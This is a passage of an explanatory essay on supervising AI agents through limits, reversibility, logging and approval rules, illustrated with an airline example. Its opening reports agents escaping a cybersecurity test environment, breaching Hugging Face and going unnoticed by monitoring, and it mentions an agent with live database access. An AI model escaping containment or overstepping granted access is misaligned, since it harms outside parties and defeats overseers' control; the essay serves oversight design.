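Both users had given an agent more access than the task required. OpenAI's evaluators made a different mistake in July 2026, when they overestimated how well a closed test environment would contain agents. They were testing the agents' ability to solve cybersecurity problems, and the agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

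*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about a week, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the evaluators. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

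The evaluators had therefore not foreseen that the agents would leave the environment, that the environment would fail to contain them, or that the monitoring would raise no alert. They had relied on the limits and records they had in place, and both failed.

### Can an overseer supervise what she can't predict?

One position is that an overseer who can't predict an agent can't supervise it. She has to stop a fast action before it starts, and to approve an action she needs some idea of its consequences. Mitchell and colleagues list foreseeing those consequences among the tasks of users who approve an agent's steps. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when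 it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers and employers to help overseers stay attentive, for instance with deliberate pauses and rules for rotating people through the job. But if an overseer has no idea what an action will do, requiring her approval does little more than delay it.

The opposing position is that limits, reversibility and a record of actions can stand in for prediction. *GoEX* (2024) proposed an early version of this in a design for software that runs agents. People evaluate the results of an agent's actions instead of checking each action beforehand, provided that they can undo an action or confine the damage. A user could also require a group of operations to either all succeed or change nothing. Similarly, a bank sets a spending limit, keeps a statement and can reverse a charge, without predicting what each cardholder will buy.

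Many people already seem to use agents this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and other products. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to outsiders. More experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. However, Anthropic was studying its own products, and a tiny fraction of millions can still be thousands of actions.

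The finding about interruptions supports both sides. These users let the agent run and reacted to what it did, so they didn't have to predict each step. But to notice something unusual, they needed some expectation of what it would normally do.

### Where each position fails

No one can fully predict an agent's behavior, so an overseer who required full prediction could never give an agent an open-ended task. Even accurate prediction isn't enough by itself. An overseer who correctly gives every run of the record-merging agent a 2% chance of deleting the table is perfectly calibrated, but still loses the table about four times in 200 runs.

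Limiting the agent also fails in other ways, because every limit has gaps and some effects can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the world, which may be only partly reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a file doesn't retract a version the company has already released, and canceling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has copied.

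An action that looks reversible may not be. If the airline restores Monday night's backup on Wednesday, it loses Tuesday's bookings. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran experiments with files and databases and found that recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery method people used.

They also drew up a five-level scale of reversibility and rated 536 tools that agents can use. When they translated the tools' built-in labels into this scale, the ratings differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. An AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft. An overseer who relies on a tool's label or on one person's judgment may therefore be wrong about what she can undo.

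Small permitted actions can also add up. An agent that may refund $20 without approval can lose $20,000 in a thousand mistaken refunds. An agent that may both read customer records and send email can leak the records, although each permission looks harmless alone.

A record helps only if someone reads it and acts on it in time, as OpenAI's missed warning signs show. And strict limits make an agent less useful. Fowler said Operator's constant pauses to ask for information were one of its biggest limitations.

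Limits can replace much of the prediction but not all of it. An overseer who relies on them has to know what the software around the agent would allow instead of what the agent will do, which is usually easier. She can test a spending limit in a minute by trying to exceed it, whereas no test of reasonable size can show that the agent will never try. The Hugging Face breach is a warning that even specialists can misjudge what the software allows, especially when an agent is capable enough to look for gaps.

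### Putting the limits in the software

Because ordinary software carries out the model's tool requests, it can also refuse them. A rule in that software holds however the model interprets its instructions. The airline's supervisor could set up her agent like this:

1. List every tool and login the agent has, and write down the worst thing that each could do, alone or together with the others.
2. Take away what the work doesn't need. An agent that only quotes prices needs no access to payment.
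3. Set limits on amounts and on totals. With at most $200 per refund and 20 refunds a day, the worst possible day of refunds costs $4,000, even if every one of them is wrong.
4. Save the old version of a record before the agent changes it, and practice restoring it.
5. Delay what can't be reversed later. If refunds wait an hour before they go out, staff have an hour to cancel a wrong one.
6. Have a person approve whatever remains irreversible.
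7. Log each action under its own number, and have someone read a sample every day.

The log also matters to travelers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that people affected by an action be able to dispute it by citing its number, without access to the company's internal systems.

Permission rules should depend on what the agent is trying to do with a tool as well as which tool it is using. The same "delete" command may remove a draft reply or a customer's account. Waghmare and Sufi compared such rules with a simpler one that only distinguishes reading from writing. In 29 recorded runs where they could trace an attack on the agent to a particular action, their rules stopped that action for approval every time, and the simple rule did so 18 times. Their rules added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, or about one per 134 runs. The evidence is preliminary because they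 tested their own system on existing recordings, but it suggests that approvals don't have to be frequent to be useful.

Requiring approval only for changes that could do real damage reduces approval fatigue. Suppose a supervisor gets 200 requests a day, four of them wrong and scattered at random, and she stops reading carefully after the first 50. On average, three of the four will get through. If she gets only the 20 that could do real damage, she can read them all. Each request should show her the booking before and after the change and the amount involved, because she can't judge a request that only names a tool.

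### Matching permissions to forecasts

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring higher reliability from an agent the more it acts alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use.

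For the airline, the supervisor can decide this separately for each type of request. Her forecasts for a type are good if she has tested enough cases and her logged forecasts have since been about right. Otherwise they are weak. The table assumes that the agent usually succeeds. If the agent reliably fails at a type of request, her forecasts for it are excellent, but she should give the work to a person.

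| If the agent gets it wrong | Her forecasts are good | Her forecasts are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo it quickly and cheaply, such as a seat choice | The agent acts alone, and she checks a small random sample | The agent acts alone with undo in place, and she checks a larger sample |
| Staff can repair it at some cost, such as a refund or a flight change | The agent acts alone up to a limit, and a person approves anything above it | The agent prepares the change, and a person approves it |
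| Nobody can undo it, such as sending personal data to an outsider | The agent prepares the action, and a person approves it | The agent has no tool for it, and a person does it |

The table's rows follow from basic risk calculations, and the incidents show what can happen when an agent has more access than the table would give it. Lemkin's agent had access to a live database, and he was relying on an instruction alone to restrain it. But nobody seems to have run a trial comparing arrangements like these, so the airline should treat the exact boundaries as a starting point and adjust them to its own costs.

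Requests of one type can fall in different rows. A mistaken $30 refund costs the airline far less than a mistaken $3,000 one, so the supervisor might let the agent issue small refunds long before large ones. She can also move a request up a row by changing the system around it. If the airline keeps deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, staff can undo a deletion if they notice it in that time.

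As her forecasts improve, she can move a request to the left, and the evidence she needs depends on the row. A few dozen clean runs may be enough for seat choices. When an error would cost $50,000, she can't collect enough clean runs to stop requiring approval. After any update to the agent, every type of request goes back to the right-hand column until she has rerun her tests.
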